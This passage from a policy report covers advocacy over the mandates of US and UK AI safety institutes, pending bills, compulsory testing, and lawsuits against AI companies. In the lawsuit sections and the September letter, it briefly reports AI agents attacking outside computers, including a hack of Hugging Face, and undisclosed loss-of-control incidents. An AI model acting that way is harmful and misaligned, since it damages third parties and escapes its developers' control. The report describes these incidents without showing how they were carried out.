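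In September more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right made a more modest request, urging the White House to publish its voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models before release, according to Gold's *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (2026). Protect Democracy Project had asked the Commerce Department for the complete text a month earlier in its *Freedom of Information Act Request* (2026), and has since sued over the framework.

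Groups that disagree about which harms matter most can all support publication. A civil-rights lawyer needs the text to see whether the tests cover discrimination, and a campaigner worried about loss of control needs it to see whether they cover deception. The framework is also voluntary, so without the text nobody outside the government and the companies can tell whether a developer has followed it.

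On 16 September, twenty organisations and five individuals sent the Senate the most ambitious set of demands. Their letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), called for binding government safety standards for advanced AI and compulsory independent audits. The signatories wanted models examined before companies deploy them "both internally and externally". That would cover models a laboratory uses for its own research but never sells, which today's tests before public release can miss. They also wanted Congress to set a minimum that states could exceed.

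The signatories based their case on "catastrophic and plausibly existential risks". They mentioned products that endanger users and listed stronger rules on children's chatbots among other measures deserving attention, but did not mention discrimination, privacy or misinformation. Several signatories work on those harms, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen. Common Cause had also joined civil-rights groups that month in writing to Senate leaders about racial steering in housing. It may have thought separate letters would be more effective than one long list.

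The letter's demand about state laws would probably help people facing discrimination more than its demand for audits. Illinois and other states already restrict biased hiring software, and those rules would survive if Congress set only a minimum standard. The letter doesn't name the US institute, so senators could meet all its demands by giving the work to another agency.

### What the two bills would do

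Lawmakers have mostly considered milder measures. Representative Jay Obernolte, who co-sponsored one of the failed 2024 bills, introduced the AI Security and Innovation Act on 18 June 2026. He also drafted the much larger Great American AI Act with Lori Trahan, a Democrat.

| | AI Security and Innovation Act | Great American AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the institute | Inside NIST; the commerce secretary may study a move | Outside NIST, still in the Commerce Department |
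| Money authorised | $20 million a year, 2027 to 2032 | $300 million over 2027 to 2029 |
| Duty on developers | None; they may sign voluntary agreements | Frontier companies must have a licensed auditor, but needn't follow its advice |
| State AI laws | Remain, but states can't regulate a company with information it gives the institute | Federal law would override some of them |
| Latest status | Approved in committee on 25 June 2026; no later action recorded | Not introduced as of July 2026 |

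The smaller bill, the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), would rename the institute the Center for AI Security and Innovation, its third new name of the Trump presidency. It would require the director to make agreements with willing developers, evaluate American and foreign models, and support voluntary standards. The director would join White House discussions of AI policy and could send advice directly to the National Security Council. That would address one of the institute's main weaknesses in 2026, when officials made major decisions about new models with little regard for its tests.

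The bill names national security and economic security as risks to measure, and does not mention discrimination or privacy. But it introduces the two named risks with the word "including", and lets the director evaluate "any relevant artificial intelligence system". A future director could therefore study hiring software without asking Congress for a wider remit, though the present administration is unlikely to appoint a director who would.

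The bill's publication rules are weaker than its supporters might like. The director would have to publish standards and guidelines after consulting AI developers, but could choose whether to publish evaluations. If Congress had passed the bill before June 2026, the White House could still have told the director to keep evaluation results private. Information from a company would be exempt from freedom of information requests, and the institute could release it only with that company's consent.

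It would also do little to make the institute independent. The commerce secretary would appoint the director, and the White House could still force the director out. Transformer argues that a statute would at least protect the institute from an administration that wanted to abolish it, and might help it attract talent. That protection would be temporary, because the section would expire after five years.

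The science committee approved the bill by 29 votes to 0, according to the House Science Committee's *Full Committee Markup*. The bill authorises $20 million, double what Congress provided for 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A House rule that caps new spending prevented members from offering amendments to raise the figure. The committee's Republican chairman, Babin, thought the institute should perhaps get even more than those amendments proposed, according to *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup*. The authorised amount is only a ceiling, and Congress would have to vote the actual funds each year.

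*AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), a tracker run by the American Institute of Physics, lists the committee vote as the latest action on the bill. The bill will lapse unless both chambers pass it before the present Congress ends in early January 2027.

Under the draft Great American AI Act, the institute would license and oversee private auditors. This would make it more like a regulator, though the auditors would inspect the models. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the institute could also hire experts above the usual federal pay limits and would work with CISA on the security of open-source software. Civil society organisations and unions objected to the part that would override state AI laws, which one group called "a generational mistake". Transformer reports that the draft lost most of its Democratic support because of this part, and that its sponsors have since tried to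 pass other provisions separately.

The larger bill, as written, is a poor trade for groups concerned with discrimination. They could lose state laws that already protect people in exchange for a better-funded institute and audits that may not cover bias.

### Would compulsory testing end cooperation?

The main objection to new powers is that they could damage the trust that leads companies to share information with the institutes. A developer can hand over an early version of a model, switch off its safeguards for the testers and explain odd results. If the testers could block the model's release, the developer's lawyers would probably tell its engineers to say as little as possible. De Zoete credits "trusted relationships" for his institute's access. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then advising Trump on AI, warned that overzealous testing by any agency could slow the release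 of new models.

Voluntary cooperation, however, is least reliable when a company has something to hide. The September signatories complained that AI companies had not been fully open about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models. There is little direct evidence on how companies behave once testing is compulsory. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to a general-purpose model and evaluate it, but that power took effect only in August 2026.

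The quality of the tests is a better reason for caution. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies how AI agents are evaluated, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard way to test how safely agents act, even on a task like booking a flight. Testers used to check only whether the final booking was right, which misses serious mistakes an agent makes along the way. An institute that had to pass or fail every new agent now would rely on methods its own staff don't fully trust.

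Congress could avoid much of this problem by requiring companies to submit their models for testing without setting a standard they must pass. The institute would test each model and publish what it safely could, and a separate office would decide whether to act. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a similar split between the institute and an enforcement office. Companies would still be more guarded than they are now, because their answers could lead to penalties. The AI Security and Innovation Act addresses this by barring any government from using the information a company supplies to regulate that company, but then no regulator could use a company's admission of a dangerous fault.

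### Would closeness to the White House help?

According to the Associated Press, some people think the US institute could become more prominent and get more money if it reported to the White House. The British experience gives this view some support. The UK institute works closely with the prime minister's advisers, and Burnham read MPs its warning about loss of control within a day of receiving it. If Trump's advisers listened to the American institute, it could affect decisions it has so far had no part in.

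But the UK institute has kept publishing its research while gaining influence, and it had a large budget before it moved to the Cabinet Office. By the time the American institute's staff began reporting to the White House, the institute had lost its permanent director and was publishing much less than before, and its budget had not grown. If the president's advisers want to make it more influential, they could start by appointing a director and asking Congress for more money, neither of which requires controlling what it publishes.

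## How do civil society organisations press their case, and what has worked?

Civil society organisations have had more success blocking proposals than changing what an institute studies. They probably helped keep state AI laws in force in the US and improve the EU's code of practice. But no campaign has put discrimination back into the remit of the British or American institute.

The table compares ten means of advocacy by target and cost.

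| Means | Whom it targets | Main cost to the organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Response to a consultation | Officials who are drafting a text | Expert staff time, on the government's timetable |
| Seat in a consortium or advisory group | An institute's technical staff | Continuing staff time, and accepting the host's terms |
| Evidence to a parliamentary committee | Legislators, and ministers through them | Days or weeks of work |
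| Research and opinion surveys | Ministers, legislators and journalists | Months of work, plus fees for a polling company |
| Press statement | Journalists and the public | A few hours |
| Coalition letter | Whoever can take the decision | Little money, but compromises on wording |
| Freedom of information request | The agency that holds the documents | Little to file, a lot to enforce in court |
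| Event alongside a summit | Delegates and the press | Venue, travel and months of planning |
| Pressure on election candidates | People who may soon hold office | Campaign money, and a risk of looking partisan |
| Litigation | Companies or governments, through a judge | Years of legal work |

### Official channels

An organisation that answers a consultation can propose exact wording, which officials can adopt quietly. CDT Europe did this with the first draft of the EU's code, and the second draft included some of what it wanted. A response counts for less when officials receive thousands. The White House received more than 10,000 comments on its AI Action Plan in 2025, and then told NIST to remove misinformation from its risk framework.

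Organisations that join a consortium see technical drafts early and have a chance to correct them. The Federation of American Scientists (2024), a member of NIST's consortium, described it as NIST's main way of working with the private sector on AI. Members commented on the October 2026 practices for incidents with AI agents before NIST published them, though it isn't clear what difference their comments made. Members could not stop NIST from removing fairness from their research agreement in March 2025.

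Giving evidence to a legislative committee works more slowly. Committee members can put an organisation's argument to a minister in public, and in Britain the government normally has to reply to the committee's report. The Joint Committee on Human Rights took written evidence and called for an AI Bill, but ministers did not commit to one.

Campaigners also approach legislators individually. Lord Watson, a Labour peer, told the Lords in June 2026 that more than 100 members of both Houses had joined ControlAI's campaign for binding rules on the most powerful models, according to Hansard. In the same debate Lord Tarassenko, an independent peer, described his proposed bill to make the UK institute an independent statutory body. He feared that a future government could repurpose or close it overnight. The bill wasn't drawn in the ballot for debating time.

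In the US, party leaders can take a subject away from the committees. Merve Hickok and Marc Rotenberg, who run CAIDP, recall in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (2026) that they wrote to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, in June 2023 to ask for public hearings on AI. Schumer instead held nine private forums that gave technology executives privileged access. Hickok and Rotenberg think the secrecy helped cause several AI bills to fail, while Schumer blamed Republicans for leaving the negotiations. Hickok and Rotenberg repeated their request on 30 November 2026, and Senate Democrats re-elected Schumer as their leader the next day.

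### Research and opinion surveys

The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute surveyed 3,513 people in the UK in late 2024 and published the results in March 2025 as *How do people feel about AI?* Of those surveyed, 72% said they would be more comfortable with AI if laws and regulations governed it, up from 62% two years earlier, and 88% thought it important that the government or regulators could stop the use of an AI product that posed a risk of serious harm.

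Politicians can quote such findings. In the Lords debate, Lord Holmes, a Conservative who wants an AI Bill, cited the Ada Lovelace Institute's judgement that the government's approach was "increasingly out of step with public attitudes". The minister did not have to act on it, and the government still had no AI Bill at the end of the year.

The survey is better evidence for giving regulators stronger powers than for giving an institute a broad remit. Someone who wants the state to be able to withdraw a dangerous product may have no view on whether an institute or an equality regulator should test for bias. A minister could therefore accept all of these findings and still keep bias out of the institute's remit, on the grounds that another body should test for it.

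American polling has similar limits. In a letter from around forty organisations, the Economic Policy Institute cited a poll in which 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans wanted to keep existing rules on AI security. Fewer supported new regulation (63% of Democrats and 59% of Republicans), which suggests that campaigners have an easier time defending existing rules than proposing new ones.

### Statements, letters, documents and summits

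Press statements take little effort and often get into the first day's coverage because reporters need a critic quickly. Such coverage was the main achievement of the British statements of February 2025, and ministers kept the narrow remit. When the White House announced its voluntary accord with six AI companies in September 2026, campaigners called for stronger protections the same day, according to Alaska Native News' *‘As Dangerous As It Is Absurd’*. President Trump had already signed the accord, so they could only hope to affect what came next.

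A coalition letter shows a legislator how many organisations would support or oppose a vote. In June 2026 Demand Progress, a progressive campaign group, and more than 130 other organisations asked Congress to reject the Great American AI Act, a draft bill that would override some state AI laws. In *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026), they accepted that parts of the draft were worthwhile, such as stronger federal standards-setting, but wanted Congress to pass those separately. The list of signatories published by Check My Ads includes unions and consumer groups as well as Chorus America and the Folk Alliance International. Such varied groups could jointly oppose a ban on state laws even though they probably have no common view on how to evaluate a frontier model.

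The groups got more signatures when they asked for even less. In *250+ Orgs to Congress*, a Demand Progress coalition opposed adding a ban on state AI laws to a defence spending bill. Signatories included Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA.

Freedom of information requests are meant to uncover unannounced decisions. Protect Democracy Project went to court over the White House's testing framework, but officials still withheld key documents. The request cost little, but enforcing one requires lawyers. Such requests may still be one of the few ways to find out what an institute tests if it no longer publishes assessments.

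Events held alongside a summit give excluded groups access to the visiting press and some of the delegates. During the week of the Bletchley summit, Connected by Data brought a panel of eleven randomly selected members of the public to the AI Fringe, a programme of talks in London. The panel's published recommendations included a bigger role for citizens in governing AI. Ministers launched the UK institute the same week, so the panel came too late to affect the institute's original remit.

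### Pressure on candidates

Campaigners who approach election candidates hope to get a promise while the candidates need votes, and to hold them to it later. On 7 October 2026, less than four weeks before the midterm elections, *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates* (Gold, 2026) reported that Guardrails Action, which had also signed the June letter, had warned politicians in a new letter that they would face "active, mobilized opposition" if they didn't commit to safety regulations.

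The threat had to compete with one backed by far more money. Curi (2026), in *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*, reported the same day that Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC (a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections), would spend $1.2 million on advertising against three candidates. All three had the support of Leading the Future, the AI industry's super PAC, which had raised over $140 million. One was Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat. A coalition had asked him and other Democrats in April to reject Leading the Future's endorsement (Tech Oversight Project, *Disavow Support from Trump-Backed AI Super PACs*, 2026).

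Some candidates seem to have feared the industry's money before anyone spent it in their races. Common Dreams' *'F\*ck the Consultants'* relays a Politico report that Democratic advisers were privately telling candidates in close races to avoid talking about AI regulation.

It is harder to show that the money won elections. CNBC counted 25 primary victories among the 28 candidates Leading the Future had backed, with two results still to come. Public First Action, which supports regulation, had backed candidates in 11 races and lost only one. Since both groups won nearly every race, they were probably choosing candidates who would have won anyway. They clashed directly over Alex Bores, a New York Democrat whom Public First Action supported and Leading the Future opposed, and he lost.

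The campaigners' most tangible success was the withdrawal of a $25 million donation to Leading the Future. According to Curi, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, withdrew it after pressure from technology workers, whom Guardrails Alliance had helped to organise. The donation was about twenty times what Guardrails Alliance planned to spend on its advertisements.

The Democrats then won both chambers of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote. The poll asked about the two together, so some of these voters may have been angry about electricity bills and not care about pre-deployment testing.

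There is no sign yet that the Guardrails Action letter changed a candidate's position. In October, Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic Senate candidate in Michigan, proposed a new agency that could inspect laboratories and block releases. Common Dreams' *El-Sayed Releases Policy Proposal to Get AI Development 'Under Control'* attributes the timing to recent warnings from AI executives. He had already called for a pause in advanced AI development in September.

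Even candidates who keep their promises may not be able to pass a law. The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) notes that Trump has resisted anything that could hold the industry back. If he vetoed a bill, Congress could override him only with two-thirds of the votes in each chamber. Lau and colleagues give Democrats 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, so a united party would still need at least 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

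### The San Francisco lawsuit

On 12 November four non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI, Elon Musk's AI company, in San Francisco Superior Court. The plaintiffs are Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, the children's safety group Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. Public Citizen and the Alliance had asked for binding standards less than two months earlier, when they signed the September letter to the Senate published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026).

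The plaintiffs want the judge to stop the five companies from developing or releasing new AI models. Their argument has three main steps:

1. The companies know that they can't reliably control their systems. The plaintiffs cite attacks by AI agents on outside computers and the executives' own warnings about catastrophe.
2. Continuing to build such systems endangers public health and interferes with other people's property, which makes it a public nuisance.
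3. California's Unfair Competition Law allows a court to stop business practices that are unlawful or unfair.

The plaintiffs also have to show that they are entitled to sue, because a private plaintiff can use the Unfair Competition Law only if it has lost money or property. According to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, they say they had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the harms. In 2023 the California Supreme Court held that an organisation can meet the requirement by using staff time to counter a practice that threatens its mission, provided the work wasn't just preparation for the lawsuit. The companies will presumably ask for evidence that resources were diverted, so the plaintiffs may have to disclose internal records.

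The evidence of past attacks is the strongest part of the case, and the proposed remedy is the weakest because the judge would have to stop research at five companies, while their competitors carried on, to prevent mostly future harms. A judge who accepted the argument might prefer a narrower order, such as outside checks on how a company contains its agents. Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building* explained the day after the filing that nothing had changed for users. By early December there was no report of a ruling.

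California sued OpenAI in the same court four days after the non-profits did. The state's claim is easier to prove because it concerns one event, the July attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, and what OpenAI told the public about its precautions. AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) quotes the attorney general calling the attack one of 80 known incidents. OpenAI replied that the state had singled it out over a problem that every major laboratory had identified.

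In *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026), Stanford law professor Daniel Ho sees two possible benefits from the suit. A judge could order better monitoring and other safeguards, and OpenAI might have to disclose documents that give a fuller account of what happened. Disclosure could help even if the state loses, though a settlement might keep the documents private.

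Neither suit would directly change an institute's remit. Florida's case against OpenAI is the closest to the institutes' work. In September the state asked a judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight, and the motion was still pending in mid-November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. If a court ordered such oversight, someone would have to test the models, and the US institute already has staff who know how to do that.

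### Did advocacy cause the decisions?

A decision that follows a campaign may have had nothing to do with it. Four questions help to separate influence from coincidence: whether the organisations asked for something specific, whether the decision then went their way, whether officials credited them, and whether there were stronger causes, such as an incident or a change of government. The table applies these questions to six episodes.

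| Episode | Specific demand? | Did the decision follow? | Did officials credit it? | Stronger causes | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters to Congress, 2024 | Yes: funding and a law | No law | Congress passed nothing that could credit it | A new president and Congress | None on the law; perhaps some on the institute's survival |
| Protests over bias in the UK, February 2025 | No: critics wanted different things | No | No known credit | Growth policy and relations with Washington | None visible |
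| Objections to the EU risk list, March 2025 | Yes: make discrimination compulsory again | Partly | No known credit | Lawmakers who negotiated the Act objected too | Probably some |
| Conservative letter on testing, May 2026 | Yes: compulsory tests before release | Partly: a voluntary process | No known credit | Alarm over Claude Mythos | Small at most |
| Letter against the Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Yes: reject it | Yes, up to July | No known credit | Existing opposition in Congress | Probably some |
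| Letter to the Senate, September 2026 | Yes: binding standards and audits | Not yet | No known credit | Incidents with AI agents | Too early to tell |

Trump signed his order on testing on 2 June, within weeks of the May letter reported by The Decoder, but he did not make the tests compulsory, which was the signatories' main demand. In the Lords debate two days later, Lord Taylor attributed the order to Anthropic's warning about its Mythos model. His explanation is more convincing than one based on the letter's timing, because the order dealt mainly with cyberattack, the danger that Mythos had made obvious. The letter may still have reassured Trump that some of his supporters would accept testing.

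Similarly, thirteen days after the signatories of the September letter asked for mandatory audits, the White House published its accord, in which six companies agreed to outside assessments of their safety practices. The Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* found that the commitments went little further than what leading companies had already promised, though according to the accord it may make sense to turn them into law over time. Three Democratic senators also introduced a bill on AI risk before the midterms, according to PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms*, which linked the push for regulation to rogue agents and anxious voters.

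The June letter is more likely to have worked, because its signatories opposed the part of the draft that lost it most of its Democratic support. But many legislators had their own reasons to protect state laws. Seven months earlier, Matsui (2025), a Democratic congresswoman from California, had defended her state's new transparency law for large AI companies. The coalition probably helped by making it easier for wavering members to oppose the draft.

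Campaigners in the US also have an advantage when they want to block a bill, because it needs to pass both chambers and usually needs the president's approval, so they can stop it at any of these stages. When a remit rests on executive decisions, there is no bill to block. In the UK, Peter Kyle dropped bias from the institute's remit without a vote, so his critics could lobby only the minister who had just made the decision.

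These four questions can miss quiet influence, because an official may take an idea from a private meeting without crediting the source. Official credit can also mislead, because ministers may cite a charity that supports a decision they had already made.

### What each choice costs in influence

A coalition with industry can reach politicians who would ignore a rights group on its own, but it also gives companies a say in what the coalition asks for. The 2024 letters to Congress left out discrimination. That was a reasonable compromise for an organisation whose main concern was the institute's existence, but for a civil-rights group, signing would have meant supporting a campaign for a narrow remit.

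Critics sometimes object to the partnership itself. In early 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, jointly proposed a California ballot measure on child safety. In March, EPIC (2026), a privacy organisation, joined a coalition that asked OpenAI to withdraw it. The coalition thought the measure's protections were too narrow, objected to its limits on families' right to sue, and feared that companies responsible for harm would write their own rules. Common Sense Media could reply that a measure with OpenAI's support was more likely to pass than one OpenAI spent money to defeat.

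A civil society group that joins an institute's consortium learns what the institute is planning. In return, the institute can say that it consulted civil society, whether or not it listened. A member could protect itself by publishing its own comments where the agreement allows, and by deciding in advance what change of terms would make it leave. Groups that stay outside can criticise more freely, but they may not learn of a decision until it is final.

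An advocacy group's funding affects how people receive its arguments. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, also helps lead Public First Action, which has received money from Anthropic. Anthropic confirmed that the money could not be used directly to influence elections, according to the Financial Times article *Democrats fear Big Tech lobby groups as AI fight looms*. In the same article, Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democratic congresswoman, warns that Democrats who take AI money "will lose authority and trust".

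The donation doesn't prove that Anthropic shapes what Carson's groups ask for. The rules that Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed in May would apply to Anthropic as well as its competitors. But opponents can portray a demand for compulsory testing as one company's attempt to burden smaller rivals, and officials hostile to Anthropic have an easy reason to dismiss it. An organisation that wants to advise on an institute's remit would do well to publish its donors and be able to name one of its proposals that its largest donor opposed.
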